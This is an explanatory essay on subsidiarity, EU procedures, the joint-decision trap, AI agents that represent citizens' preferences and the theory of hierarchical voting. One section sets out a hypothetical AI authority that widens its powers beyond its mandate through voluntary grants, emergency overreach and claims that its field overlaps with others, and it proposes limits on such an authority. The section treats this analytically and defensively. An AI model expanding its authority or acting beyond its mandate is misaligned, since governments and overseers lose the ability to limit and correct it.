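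Tariffs are a good candidate for an exclusive power of the bloc. If A1 charged 5 per cent on machine parts and A2 charged 10, importers would land the parts at A1 and drive them to A2, unless the nation put customs posts on its own roads. The EU's subsidiarity test does not apply to exclusive powers, so under similar rules A2 could not argue that the tariff was a local matter. It could still ask nation A, which controls its own budget, to pay for retraining. A single agreement with D might therefore include some promises that only the bloc can keep, some that only the nation can keep and some that only the city can keep, which affects who has to ratify it.

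### The EU's early-warning procedure

Where the Union's power is not exclusive, national parliaments can object to a proposal before it becomes law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, sends them each proposal, and they have eight weeks to reply with a "reasoned opinion" explaining why they think the proposal breaches subsidiarity. Each national parliament has two votes, divided between the chambers if there are two, for a total of 54 votes across the 27 member states.

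Opinions worth a third of the votes, currently 18, trigger a "yellow card". The Commission must then review the proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. For proposals on police and criminal justice cooperation, a quarter of the votes, or 14, is enough. An "orange card" takes a majority, 28 votes, and applies only to laws that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt jointly. If the Commission keeps the proposal after an orange card, 55 per cent of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can reject it on subsidiarity grounds.

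Between the procedure's start in December 2009 and the end of 2024, national parliaments issued three yellow cards and no orange ones. The first, in 2012, concerned a proposed regulation on the right to strike, known as Monti II. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, recounts that twelve parliaments objected and the Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support in the Council. Legal scholars have also pointed out that in most of their opinions, the parliaments attacked the regulation's merits and said little about which level should act. The Commission kept the other two proposals, which drew yellow cards in 2013 and 2016. The first was for a European public prosecutor and the second was for equal pay for workers posted abroad. Both eventually became law, although not every member state joined the prosecutor's office.

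Parliaments now use the procedure much less. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) shows that reasoned opinions peaked at 84 in 2013 and again at 65 in 2016, and that there were none in 2019. There were 32 in 2022, but no proposal drew more than five, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)640* (2023). In 2024 there were 14, six of them from Sweden's parliament, and the most contested proposal, on company taxation, received six votes. The Commission notes that it makes fewer proposals in years when its membership changes, as it did in 2019 and 2024, but that doesn't explain the low numbers in between. The counts alone don't show whether parliaments have fewer complaints or have concluded that complaining achieves little.

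Cities have no votes in the procedure. A2 would have to persuade nation A's parliament to object, or work through something like the European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians. About half of the 53 opinions that committee adopted in 2024 mentioned subsidiarity or the related principle of proportionality. Parliaments can also go to court. In 2024 France's National Assembly became the first national chamber to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law for breaching subsidiarity, in this case an asylum regulation.

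### The joint-decision trap

Lower levels of government can complain through a yellow card, but in some systems they can also block a decision. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf compared West Germany, whose federal and state governments jointly planned and paid for projects such as university buildings, with the European Community, which later became the EU. In both systems, the upper level needed unanimous or nearly unanimous consent from lower-level governments. When the governments failed to agree, the existing policy usually continued, so any government that benefited from it could preserve it by refusing to change it.

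Suppose the bloc once agreed to subsidize makers of machine parts, and circumstances have since changed. Nations A and B would now each gain 1 million a year from ending the subsidy, but C would lose 1.5 million, so C vetoes the change. A and B could pay C 1.6 million a year and each be 0.2 million ahead. But C can work out that they would pay almost 2 million, and A and B each want the other to pay the larger share. The subsidy continues while they argue. If each nation had kept its own subsidy, A could have stopped paying.

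Replacing unanimity with majority voting would itself require everyone's consent, including C's. Reform of the yellow card faces the same difficulty. In late 2024 a conference of parliamentary committees recommended lowering the card's threshold, and the Commission answered that this would require changing the treaties, as reported in Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. Every member state would have to ratify the change.

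Scharpf's account was too gloomy about the EU as a whole. Governments had already agreed in the 1980s to decide much single-market law by qualified majority, and a great deal of legislation followed. In 2006 Scharpf accepted that he had underestimated the Commission and the Court of Justice, which can change policy without unanimous consent from governments. The trap remains in areas that still require unanimity, notably taxation and treaty change. The trap also gives A2 a reason for caution that the bus example leaves out. A power can be much easier to hand up than to get back, so anyone who transfers one should also settle how to reclaim it.

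### Who judges whether a city is adequate

Under subsidiarity, nation A should leave a matter to city A2 if the city is handling it adequately, but the principle does not specify who should judge adequacy. If A2 is the judge, it can block any intervention by declaring itself adequate. If nation A is the judge, it rules on its own case. Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli concludes that subsidiarity can guide a political system that already has a final arbiter, but cannot determine who the arbiter should be. Da Silva agrees, and thinks subsidiarity is more useful in disputes between states and bodies such as churches and universities, though somebody has to settle those disputes too.

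Courts usually settle disputes between levels of government, but Canada's experience is not very encouraging. Its Supreme Court has asked whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem before letting the federal government act on it as a matter of national concern. Pollution in rivers that cross provincial borders is a typical case. According to the legal scholar Eugénie Brouillet, whom Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli cite, this test has helped to justify further centralisation instead of restraining the federal government. The test also does little to help a minority when a province is able to protect it but doesn't want to.

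Many of these disputes are about aims, because the aim largely determines which level should decide. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli imagine a province that attracts businesses with low taxes and weak protection for workers, and whose neighbours complain that it is forcing them to cut their own social services. The province does not share the aim of redistributing income, so it sees no harm that a higher level needs to prevent. In the tariff case, if the aim is cheaper machine parts across the whole bloc, only the bloc can achieve it, but if the aim is to keep A2's factories open, nation A could do that with a subsidy.

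Gareth Davies made a similar criticism of the EU, arguing that its version of subsidiarity treats the Union's goals as given and covers only who should carry them out. Follesdal accepts that subsidiarity gives definite answers only once someone has settled the ultimate objectives. Subsidiarity may still be useful before then, because a rule that makes nation A publish its aim, evidence and reasons for thinking the cities cannot cope gives A2 something specific to dispute.

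### When the higher authority is an AI system

Rost applies subsidiarity to a hypothetical AI system that holds authority itself and is far more capable than any human institution. The system has power over one defined field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost argues that the efficiency reason for subsidiarity can push such a system beyond its limits. If it outperforms cities and nations at almost everything, efficiency justifies moving one power after another up to it.

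Rost describes several ways the system could gain powers beyond its original mandate. Legislatures might see how well it does its first job and vote to give it more, with each step democratic. It might exceed its mandate in a pandemic or a financial crash and get approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Or it could point to real connections between its field and neighbouring ones, since few problems stay within one legal category. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. Better performance does not defeat the argument from self-government, but protecting self-government requires institutions that can enforce limits on the system.

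How far the argument goes depends on the version of subsidiarity. Under Follesdal's 1998 definition, a higher level may take over a task if it would be more efficient or effective, and a sufficiently capable system would nearly always qualify. Article 5 also requires that the lower levels be unable to do the task sufficiently well. A2 can still run its buses even if a machine could run them better. Rost overlooks this difference when treating the lower levels' incapacity as trivial to show once the system is capable enough. Still, people tend to raise their standard for adequate service when they see better service elsewhere, so the stricter wording would probably slow the transfer of tasks to higher levels without stopping it.

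Rost also assumes a single system at the top, but acknowledges that several systems checking one another would change parts of the analysis. If A2 could use a system as capable as the bloc's, the bloc would have no advantage in skill and would keep only the advantages that come from its position, such as being able to deal with spillovers between nations.

The first of Rost's routes does not require superintelligence. Suppose nation A's delegate is good at port contracts, and A1's council asks it to handle one, then another, and eventually all of them. Each request is sensible, but after ten years nobody at A1's city hall knows how to negotiate a docking fee, and the council cannot realistically take the work back. Rost's condition of periodic renewal would help if the delegate's authority expired unless the council voted to extend it, and if the council kept enough staff to judge whether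 to do so.

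## Finding out what the members want

Even when everyone agrees which level should decide, that level's delegate has to know what its principal wants. A2's council could write a page of instructions, but negotiators receive offers nobody foresaw. Suppose D proposes to delay the tariff cut by five years in return for a deeper cut afterwards. A2's delegate must either stop and ask the council or predict its answer, and its prediction is limited by what it has already learned about the council.

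### Interviews, memory, surveys and fine-tuning

The most direct method is an interview. Anthis and colleagues limited theirs to four messages, in which the agent explains the choice and asks for the person's view, asks two follow-up questions, and signs off. The transcript then goes into the agent's prompt, the text a language model reads before it writes anything. An agent with a memory also saves what it judges worth keeping in a file and rereads it before later tasks. This spares users from repeating themselves, but a mistake in the file affects every later task. Surveys give people less room to add their own points, but everyone answers the same questions, so the answers are easy to compare.

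Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers show it many questions and the replies people wrote, and adjust its internal settings until it gives those replies a higher probability. One person seldom supplies enough examples, so developers can train the model on many people's statements and then put the individual's own in the prompt.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 1,052 American adults. In the 2026 version of the study, an AI interviewed each person for about two hours. A language model then predicted the person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

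| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and party were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview closed almost half of the remaining gap between those predictions and the person's own consistency. The fine-tuned figure comes from a different model, which scored 69.0 per cent before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it saw other people's answers to the same questions, which a delegate facing a new offer would not have.

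None of these methods improved predictions of what people did with real money in games about sharing and trust. The models' predictions were closer to the most profitable choice than the participants' actual choices were. A delegate with this fault might accept a profitable offer that A2's council would reject as an insulting split.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had less success in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, despite having a great deal of data. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's answers with the person's on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy averaged 0.748, against 0.746 for a model that had only demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between real and predicted answers averaged about 0.20, up from 0.145 with demographics alone. Kinzinger (2026)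 reached a correlation of 0.59 with models built from an existing panel survey, so the method can do better.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives and society, then tested social attitudes. Peng and colleagues had data mostly on personality, reasoning and economic choices, but tested matters such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. If this explanation is right, an hour's conversation about tariffs may be more useful to A2's delegate than extensive data on other subjects.

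Principals are also poor judges of which method suits them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people could delegate to an agent that used their written description of their preferences or to one that learned from their past choices. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that matched them better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

### A good representative leaves the outcome unchanged

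A delegate has to do more than predict survey answers, because a group's decision also depends on how its members respond to one another. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, therefore define a good representative by the group's outcome, which should be as good for each member as if the person represented had taken part.

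More exactly, let *τ* be a procedure that turns what the participants say into an outcome, and let *g*ᵢ be participant *i*'s payoff from that outcome. Agents represent the group perfectly if, for every participant *i* and every procedure *τ* under consideration,

E[*g*ᵢ | agents take part, *τ*] = E[*g*ᵢ | the people take part, *τ*],

where E is the average over chance. The largest gap between the two sides measures how badly the agents represent the group.

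Requiring a delegate to copy a person's words would be too strict, since A2's delegate can phrase an objection differently without affecting the deal. It can also be too lax, because small differences in what an agent says may grow over several rounds of discussion. Under the outcome standard, any delegate for A2 would pass if A1 and A3 would outvote A2 whatever it said, however badly the delegate expressed the city's views. Requiring equal payoffs under several procedures reduces this problem, provided A2 has some influence under at least one. The outcome standard also counts a delegate as unfaithful if it bargains better than the council would have, even though the council might welcome that.

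Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with records of 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in Britain. In each, three to five participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, to write the criticisms. They kept 330 discussions for testing, which shared no participants or questions with the training set.

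In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant worried that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model generated the same concern, while the smaller one generated only agreement with the draft. When fine-tuned models replaced one or all of the participants, the final statements had payoffs about as high as those of the originals. Models without fine-tuning did clearly worse.

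This test was fairly easy because the models wrote only the criticisms and had already read the person's own opinion on the same question. The payoffs were another model's estimates of how far each person would agree, and nobody asked the participants. Replacing one person also made little difference to how similar an AI judge found the statements, whichever model wrote the criticism, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. As with the powerless city, the agent looks adequate partly because the person it represents has little influence on the result.

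### Habermolt

*Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name on which agents discuss political questions while their users are away. An agent interviews its user and records what it learns in a memory file. It checks the open discussions on a timer that the user sets, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes a short opinion for each. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

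Agents read one another's opinions and may propose a consensus statement. Each agent ranks all the statements, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and selects the one that beats every other, if there is one. Discussions have no fixed end. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every ranking until the agents reconsider, and recalculates the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them the action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. The model checks actions against the stored memory, so it would probably miss an error in that memory.

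By May 2026 the site had 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had a mean similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, while those written after a topic interview had a mean of 0.649. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747. Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive either. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

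Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Those who explained what was wrong often wanted a weaker claim, such as calling AI "supporting" instead of "essential" infrastructure. This may be partly because agents on the site are instructed to state a clear position and avoid words such as "however". Other users wanted to add a consideration that the agent had left out, or could not understand the jargon written in their name. Correcting an agent's memory affects its future opinions but doesn't change old ones, so users with the most active agents have the most old opinions to correct.

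The site's developers also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using ten discussions. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the participants and how actionable it was, with actionability scored from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted law. In the tariff talks, "trade should be fair to every city" would score near the bottom for actionability, and "cut the tariff to 7 per cent in January" would score much higher.

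The site's own method produced the most representative statements, and a single model instructed to be specific produced the most actionable ones. But the two judges disagreed about how much less representative the specific statements were. One judge preferred the site's statements to a plain summary 62 per cent of the time, and the specific statements 26 per cent of the time. The other judge preferred them 93 and 87 per cent of the time, respectively. Some trade-off is likely, since a statement that names a date and an amount gives people more to object to, but its size is uncertain. The site's users did not rate the statements.

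### What similarity says about fidelity

Software measures similarity by turning each opinion into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording, then comparing the lists. A score near 1 means two texts are very alike. The average score is a useful warning sign. It is hard to believe that 36 people would all have opened with the same phrase, so the phrase evidently came from the model's habits.

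Fidelity is how closely a delegate's statements match those its principal would have made, and similarity between delegates doesn't measure that. If the agents of A1, A2 and A3 wrote accurate opinions and a clerk then mixed up the names so that every city had the wrong one, the average similarity would not change. Very similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. The comparison between 0.745 and 0.649 has other weaknesses. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who gave those interviews may hold more unusual views or may have joined discussions on more divisive subjects.

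The lack of corrections is no better as evidence, because a user who revises nothing may be satisfied or may never have looked. Helping to build an agent may even make people less watchful. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that "participation may drive overtrust". The paper describes interviewing people to write their agents' descriptions, and a plan to compare the agents' survey answers with the users' own. That comparison is a much better test, and A2's council could run a version by voting on thirty invented offers and checking how many of the votes its delegate had predicted.

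### Agents in discussions of AI policy

Before the budget discussions described earlier, Anthis and colleagues tried a looser task. In 1,000 simulated discussions, agents representing invented people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents, and they agreed at the first opportunity. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in 90 per cent of their own group's policies, but also in 69 per cent of policies from groups in which they had no agent. Broadly worded rules please nearly everyone, so it is hard to tell from them whether an agent did its job. The researchers therefore switched to the budget task, where more for one priority means less for another.

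When all the agents in that task ran on Google's Gemini models, an agent that stated its person's preferred percentages brought the final budget about 2.5 points closer to them. Exaggerating the percentages worked no better than stating them honestly. Every ten extra words per message brought the budget about 0.4 points closer, and speaking fifth instead of first brought it 1.8 points closer. A council should therefore give figures to its delegate, and whoever runs the talks should limit the length of messages and rotate the speaking order.

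The human participants also tried a third procedure, in which a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Each person went through all three in random order, on different topics. They rated the single AI at 6.1 out of 10, below having an agent (6.9) and taking part themselves (7.6). Having an agent closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and taking part. It closed 68 per cent of the gap on a satisfaction questionnaire and 82 per cent on a questionnaire about the fairness of the procedure.

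Participants mostly thought their agent had represented them accurately. Their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part, so some people apparently want to be present even when their agent represents them accurately. Joining the discussion shifted participants' own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. An agent that keeps defending the views a person gave in the interview may therefore fail Jarrett and colleagues' test, since the person might have changed their mind during the discussion.

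### From residents to "the city"

A city's residents don't all want the same thing. Suppose 55 per cent of A2's residents oppose the tariff cut, many of them workers in its parts factories, while 45 per cent support it because their workshops would pay less for machinery. A delegate told to "speak for A2, a city that makes machine parts" could easily oppose the cut with confidence. The council may well oppose it too, but it would negotiate differently if it knew that a modest concession could win the support of most residents.

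Researchers use "flattening" for two errors. A model may understate the differences within a group, which would hide A2's 45 per cent, or the differences between groups, which would hide how A1 differs from A2.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven language models some of a real person's survey answers and the person's demographic record, then asked for the person's answer to another question. Differences between groups in the models' answers were about a fifth of their real size, and the typical model missed 55 per cent of the clear differences. A simple statistical model trained on human answers missed 19 per cent. The language models did much better on people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on their attitudes. They also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible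 for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

The researchers then attached each person's answers to somebody else's demographic record, as the clerk did with the three cities' names. In one survey, the models' predictions reproduced 36 per cent of the real group differences when sorted by the false records, but only 12 per cent when sorted by people's true demographics. A model can therefore reproduce known differences between groups while learning little from the individuals in them.

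*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) also reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), models often simulated similar answers for groups whose real answers were very different.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that, overall, models simulating people inflated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four and showed too little disagreement within each group. For example, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67 per cent in the models' answers.

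The two findings are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues' models had eight of each person's earlier answers and Chen and colleagues' had none, but Wang and colleagues' models reproduced about as many differences without those answers. The subject may matter more. Chen and colleagues' most extreme examples involve political views, whereas Wang and colleagues' models did worst on religion and ethnic origin. Nobody can yet predict which error a model would make about A2 and tariffs, so a council should check for both.

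In Chen and colleagues' tests, models came much closer to the overall distribution of opinion when they gave a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated several perspectives within each group before combining them, which reduced the error in the predicted spread of opinion by 8 to 26 per cent compared with an earlier method. A2's delegate could similarly keep separate accounts of factory workers, workshop owners and pensioners. It would still need some real answers from each group, particularly in poorer districts. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, Peng and colleagues' simulated people were more accurate for participants with high incomes and high levels of education.

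### Errors passed up a chain

If nation A's delegate learns about residents only from the three cities' delegates, it inherits their mistakes. Independent mistakes partly cancel out. If each city's estimate of support for the tariff cut is typically off by 6 points in a random direction, the average of the three is typically off by 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. But if all three estimates are off by 6 points in the same direction, so is the average. Habermolt's agents wrote similar opinions even when users ran them on their own systems, so shared errors are a real possibility.

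The national delegate may add a distortion of its own. Suppose each delegate has a default guess of 50 per cent support and multiplies the difference between that guess and the figure it receives by *s* before reporting. After *k* levels, the original difference has been multiplied by *s*ᵏ. If real support is 60 per cent and *s* is one half, the cities' delegates report 55 per cent and the national delegate reports 52.5. If *s* is 2, they report 70 and 90 per cent. Flattening and exaggeration would both compound, but a national delegate that averaged the cities' figures would add no further error.

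None of these studies tested a chain of delegates, so applying their findings to one is an inference. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, argues that small misreadings can grow as agents interact, but offers no experiment. Anthis and colleagues suggest committees of agents that send proposals to other committees, and say that the effects are still untested. Chains can also distort accurate information. If each city passes up only its majority view, the result can be the opposite of what the national majority wants.

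The national delegate could avoid some of these errors by reading residents' own answers, but residents would lose some privacy. In one of Wang and colleagues' surveys, four demographic details were enough to single out 0.1 per cent of respondents, and adding eight survey answers raised this to 90 per cent. It would be safer for each city to send the nation counts of opinions by district and occupation, and for the nation to check them by surveying a small random sample of residents.

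## What is lost when each level passes up a single position

The bloc can adopt a position that most of its people oppose, even if every city's delegate knows exactly what its residents think of the tariff cut. This can happen because a city that reports "yes" to its nation sends the same message whether 51 or 99 per cent of its residents agree.

### Compound majorities

In a tree of votes, residents vote on their city's position, cities vote on their nation's, and nations vote on the bloc's. We assume a simple majority wins at every level and each city and each nation has one vote, which is reasonable here because the cities are all the same size, as are the nations.

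If 100,001 people vote in each city, supporters of the cut need 50,001 votes to carry a city. They need two of a nation's three cities to carry the nation, and two of the three nations to carry the bloc. So 200,004 supporters (4 × 50,001) can defeat the other 700,005 voters. That is just over 22 per cent of all voters, or about 2/9 (1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3). Each further level lowers the minimum share again.

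| Who votes | Smallest share of people that can win |
|---|---|
| Residents only | just over 1/2 (50%) |
| Residents, then three cities | just over 1/3 (33%) |
| Residents, three cities, then three nations | just over 2/9 (22%) |
| The same, then three blocs in a larger union | just over 4/27 (15%) |

With many members at each level instead of three, the minimum share of voters needed to win falls towards a quarter with two levels of voting and an eighth with three. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) also considered trees in which the voters themselves are in groups of three. In these trees, 8 of 27 voters can win with three levels, and 4,096 of 531,441 with twelve. Every voter has the same role, since exchanging two neighbours or two whole cities leaves the rules unchanged, so Bartholdi and colleagues count the tree as equitable. They prove that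 no equitable rule lets fewer than √*n* of *n* voters win, a bound of 729 voters in the larger example.

These minimums require supporters to live in exactly the right places. Böttcher and Kernell studied a less extreme case in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021). One option is correct, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. In this case a direct vote produces the correct result more often than a tree does, but the difference can be small, and it almost disappears in very large electorates. By their formulas, nine voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time choose correctly 73.3 per cent of the time in a direct vote and 71.6 per cent of the time in three groups of three.

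That result offers little reassurance in the tariff case, because it assumes that people's votes are independent. Port workers live in A1 and machinists in A2, so opinion clusters by city.

Differences between cities can also favour the tree, as Böttcher and Kernell found when turnout and voters' competence varied together from group to group. Suppose each city in nation A has 100,000 adults. In A1, 90,000 vote and 60 per cent of them support the cut. In A2 and A3, only 30,000 vote and 40 per cent of them support it. The cut wins a direct count by 78,000 to 72,000 but loses a vote by city, two to one. If non-voters in each city are split the same way as voters, only 47 per cent of all adults support the cut, so the vote by city gives the better answer.

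A tie-breaking rule can do more damage than the levels themselves. Suppose people vote in random groups of four, each group casts one vote in a group of four at the next level, and so on, with ties keeping the old policy. If each member supports a change with probability *p*, a group supports it with probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴. Starting from 70 per cent support, the chance of a "yes" is 65 per cent after one level, 57 after two and 42 after three. *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* puts the threshold at about 77 per cent support, below which each added level makes the change less likely to pass.

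### Losing the strength of preferences

Nation A's own vote on the tariff cut also loses information. A2 and A3 vote no and A1 votes yes, so the nation opposes a deal that would bring it a net gain of 3 million. The votes don't show that A1 would gain twice as much as A2 and A3 together would lose.

Theorists measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the total benefit of the best option and that of the option chosen. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) calculates it for *k* equal districts choosing among *m* options. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1, each district passes up the option with the highest total value to its residents, and the option that wins the most districts is chosen overall. Under these rules, distortion can reach 1 + *mk*/2.

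Three cities and four packages, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, are enough to produce this result. A1's residents value every package at about 1/4 but slightly prefer *w*. A2's residents care only about *x*. A3's residents value *y* at just over 1/2 and *x* at just under 1/2. The cities therefore pass *w*, *x* and *y* up to nation A. If the tie-break selects *w*, the sum of the cities' average values is about 1/4, whereas *x* would have given about 1/4 + 1 + 1/2 = 7/4. Nation A has chosen a package worth about a seventh of the best one, which matches the formula, since 1 + (4 × 3)/2 = 7.

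In this example each city knew its residents' exact values, so better interviews would not have helped. If the cities instead hold ordinary elections in which people name only their favourite, the worst-case ratio rises to 37. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) likewise separates the loss that occurs because ballots record too little from the loss that occurs because the upper level cannot see the details of local decisions.

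Lotteries reduce the worst case considerably. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) judges an option by its total distance from what voters want. With a single pool of voters, the best rule that doesn't use chance can choose an option whose total distance is up to 3 times the minimum. If equal-sized groups each pass up one option, the best guarantee without chance is somewhere between 7 and 11 times the minimum. It falls to just under 3 times if each group passes up a random member's favourite and a random group's choice wins. Governments are unlikely to set a tariff this way, but many have used lotteries to choose the people who deliberate about policy.

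### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes can also give a nation reasons that contradict its decision. Suppose D's shipping line wants to run a terminal in A1's port, and the cities of nation A agree that they should accept if and only if the deal is good for jobs and safe for the port.

| | Good for jobs? | Safe for the port? | Accept the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | Yes | No | No |
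| A3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each city's position is consistent, but nation A's position is that the deal passes both tests but should be rejected. If D asks what to change, nation A's delegate has no answer. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in 1986 for a court with three judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a sharper example, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the sacrifice is bearable, yet all three reject the purchase.

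List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another rule of the same general kind cannot solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that must judge at least two separate claims, *P* and *Q*, and the combined claim "*P* and *Q*". They ask for a rule that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
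- Anonymity: exchanging two members' views never changes the result.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such rule always gives the group views that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The proof is short for three cities. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of cities supporting a claim matters, and that the same numbers are enough for every claim. In the table, two cities support "good for jobs", two support "safe", and two deny that the deal is both. If two supporters are enough, nation A accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, nation A cannot accept "good for jobs", so completeness requires it to accept "bad for jobs", which has one supporter. One supporter is then enough for every claim, so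 nation A must also accept A1's claim that the deal is both good for jobs and safe, which contradicts "bad for jobs".

A group can avoid contradictory majority votes by giving something up. If nation A votes on the premises and derives its decision from the results, it accepts a terminal that two of its three cities reject. This method also gives cities a reason to lie. A3 objects only on jobs, but it could defeat the deal by also claiming to find the terminal unsafe, which would remove the majority for safety. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that when a group settles many connected questions in turn, whoever controls the order can affect the result. Voting only on the conclusion respects the cities' verdicts but leaves nation A with no position on jobs or safety.

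Nation A could also accept a claim only if more than two thirds of the cities support it. This prevents contradictions when it takes no more than three claims to produce one, as is the case here. But with three cities, it requires unanimity, and in the example nation A would reach no view on anything. Dropping anonymity is worse, because if the other conditions stay, the only rules left make one member a dictator, according to a theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees that List reports. Another family of rules picks the consistent set of views that has the fewest disagreements with the members' own. In the example, the views of A1, A2 and A3 tie.

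Majority voting gives consistent results if the cities can be ordered in a line so that, for each claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The result then always matches the views of the middle city, which are consistent. Discussion may bring the cities closer to such an ordering, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A negotiator would probably do best to let the vote on the deal decide whether to accept the current offer, and to pass the cities' reasons upward without presenting them as the nation's own. Nation A's delegate would then know that a safety guarantee might win over A2 and a hiring commitment might win over A3. Winning over either city would produce a majority.

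### What a city could send instead

A message can include more than a bare yes or no, such as the reasons for it. The table compares four kinds of message that A2 could send about the tariff cut.

| A2 sends | Nation A's delegate learns | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| One position | A2 opposes the cut | How strongly, and what would change its mind |
| A ranking of packages | Which alternatives A2 prefers | How much better they are, and which it would accept |
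| The distribution of views | 55 per cent oppose the cut and 45 per cent support it | Which deal the council would sign |
| A set of acceptable deals | A2 accepts the cut if it receives at least 2 million | Which acceptable deal A2 likes best |

Combining the cities' rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose A1 ranks the tariff cut first, then port investment, then a training fund. A2 ranks port investment first, then the training fund, then the cut. A3 ranks the training fund first, then the cut, then port investment. Two cities prefer the cut to port investment, two prefer port investment to the training fund, and two prefer the training fund to the cut. List shows that this puzzle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, is a special case of the discursive dilemma. A cycle need not arise when the only question is the tariff rate, because rates have a natural order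 and each city probably likes a rate less the further it is from its ideal. Packages that combine several subjects have no such order.

A set of acceptable deals is the most useful message for finding a bargain. If A2 needs at least 2 million, A3 needs at least 1 million and A1 would pay up to 6 million, nation A's delegate can see that a deal is possible. Theorists know less about this kind of message. *Metric Distortion of Obnoxious Distributed Voting* (2024), which studies two-step choices among unwanted options, leaves threshold approvals to future work. In threshold approvals, people mark every option that meets a given standard.

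With AI delegates, longer messages take much less work. Eaves (2018), in *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing*, calculated that three options have 13 possible rankings if ties count, and six have 4,683. No council could debate all 4,683, but software can tally them almost instantly. An AI delegate could also assess thousands of packages overnight, though most of its verdicts would be predictions of what the council would say. The council should therefore check those close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

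Privacy still limits what a city should send. In a district of 2,000 voters, many of the 4,683 rankings would have no more than one supporter, and someone who knew a resident's first few choices might be able to look up the rest. The city could instead report how many residents prefer each package to each of the others. Six packages make 15 pairs, and the totals for those pairs do not reveal which preferences belong to the same person. They are still enough for many voting rules, including the Schulze method that Habermolt uses.

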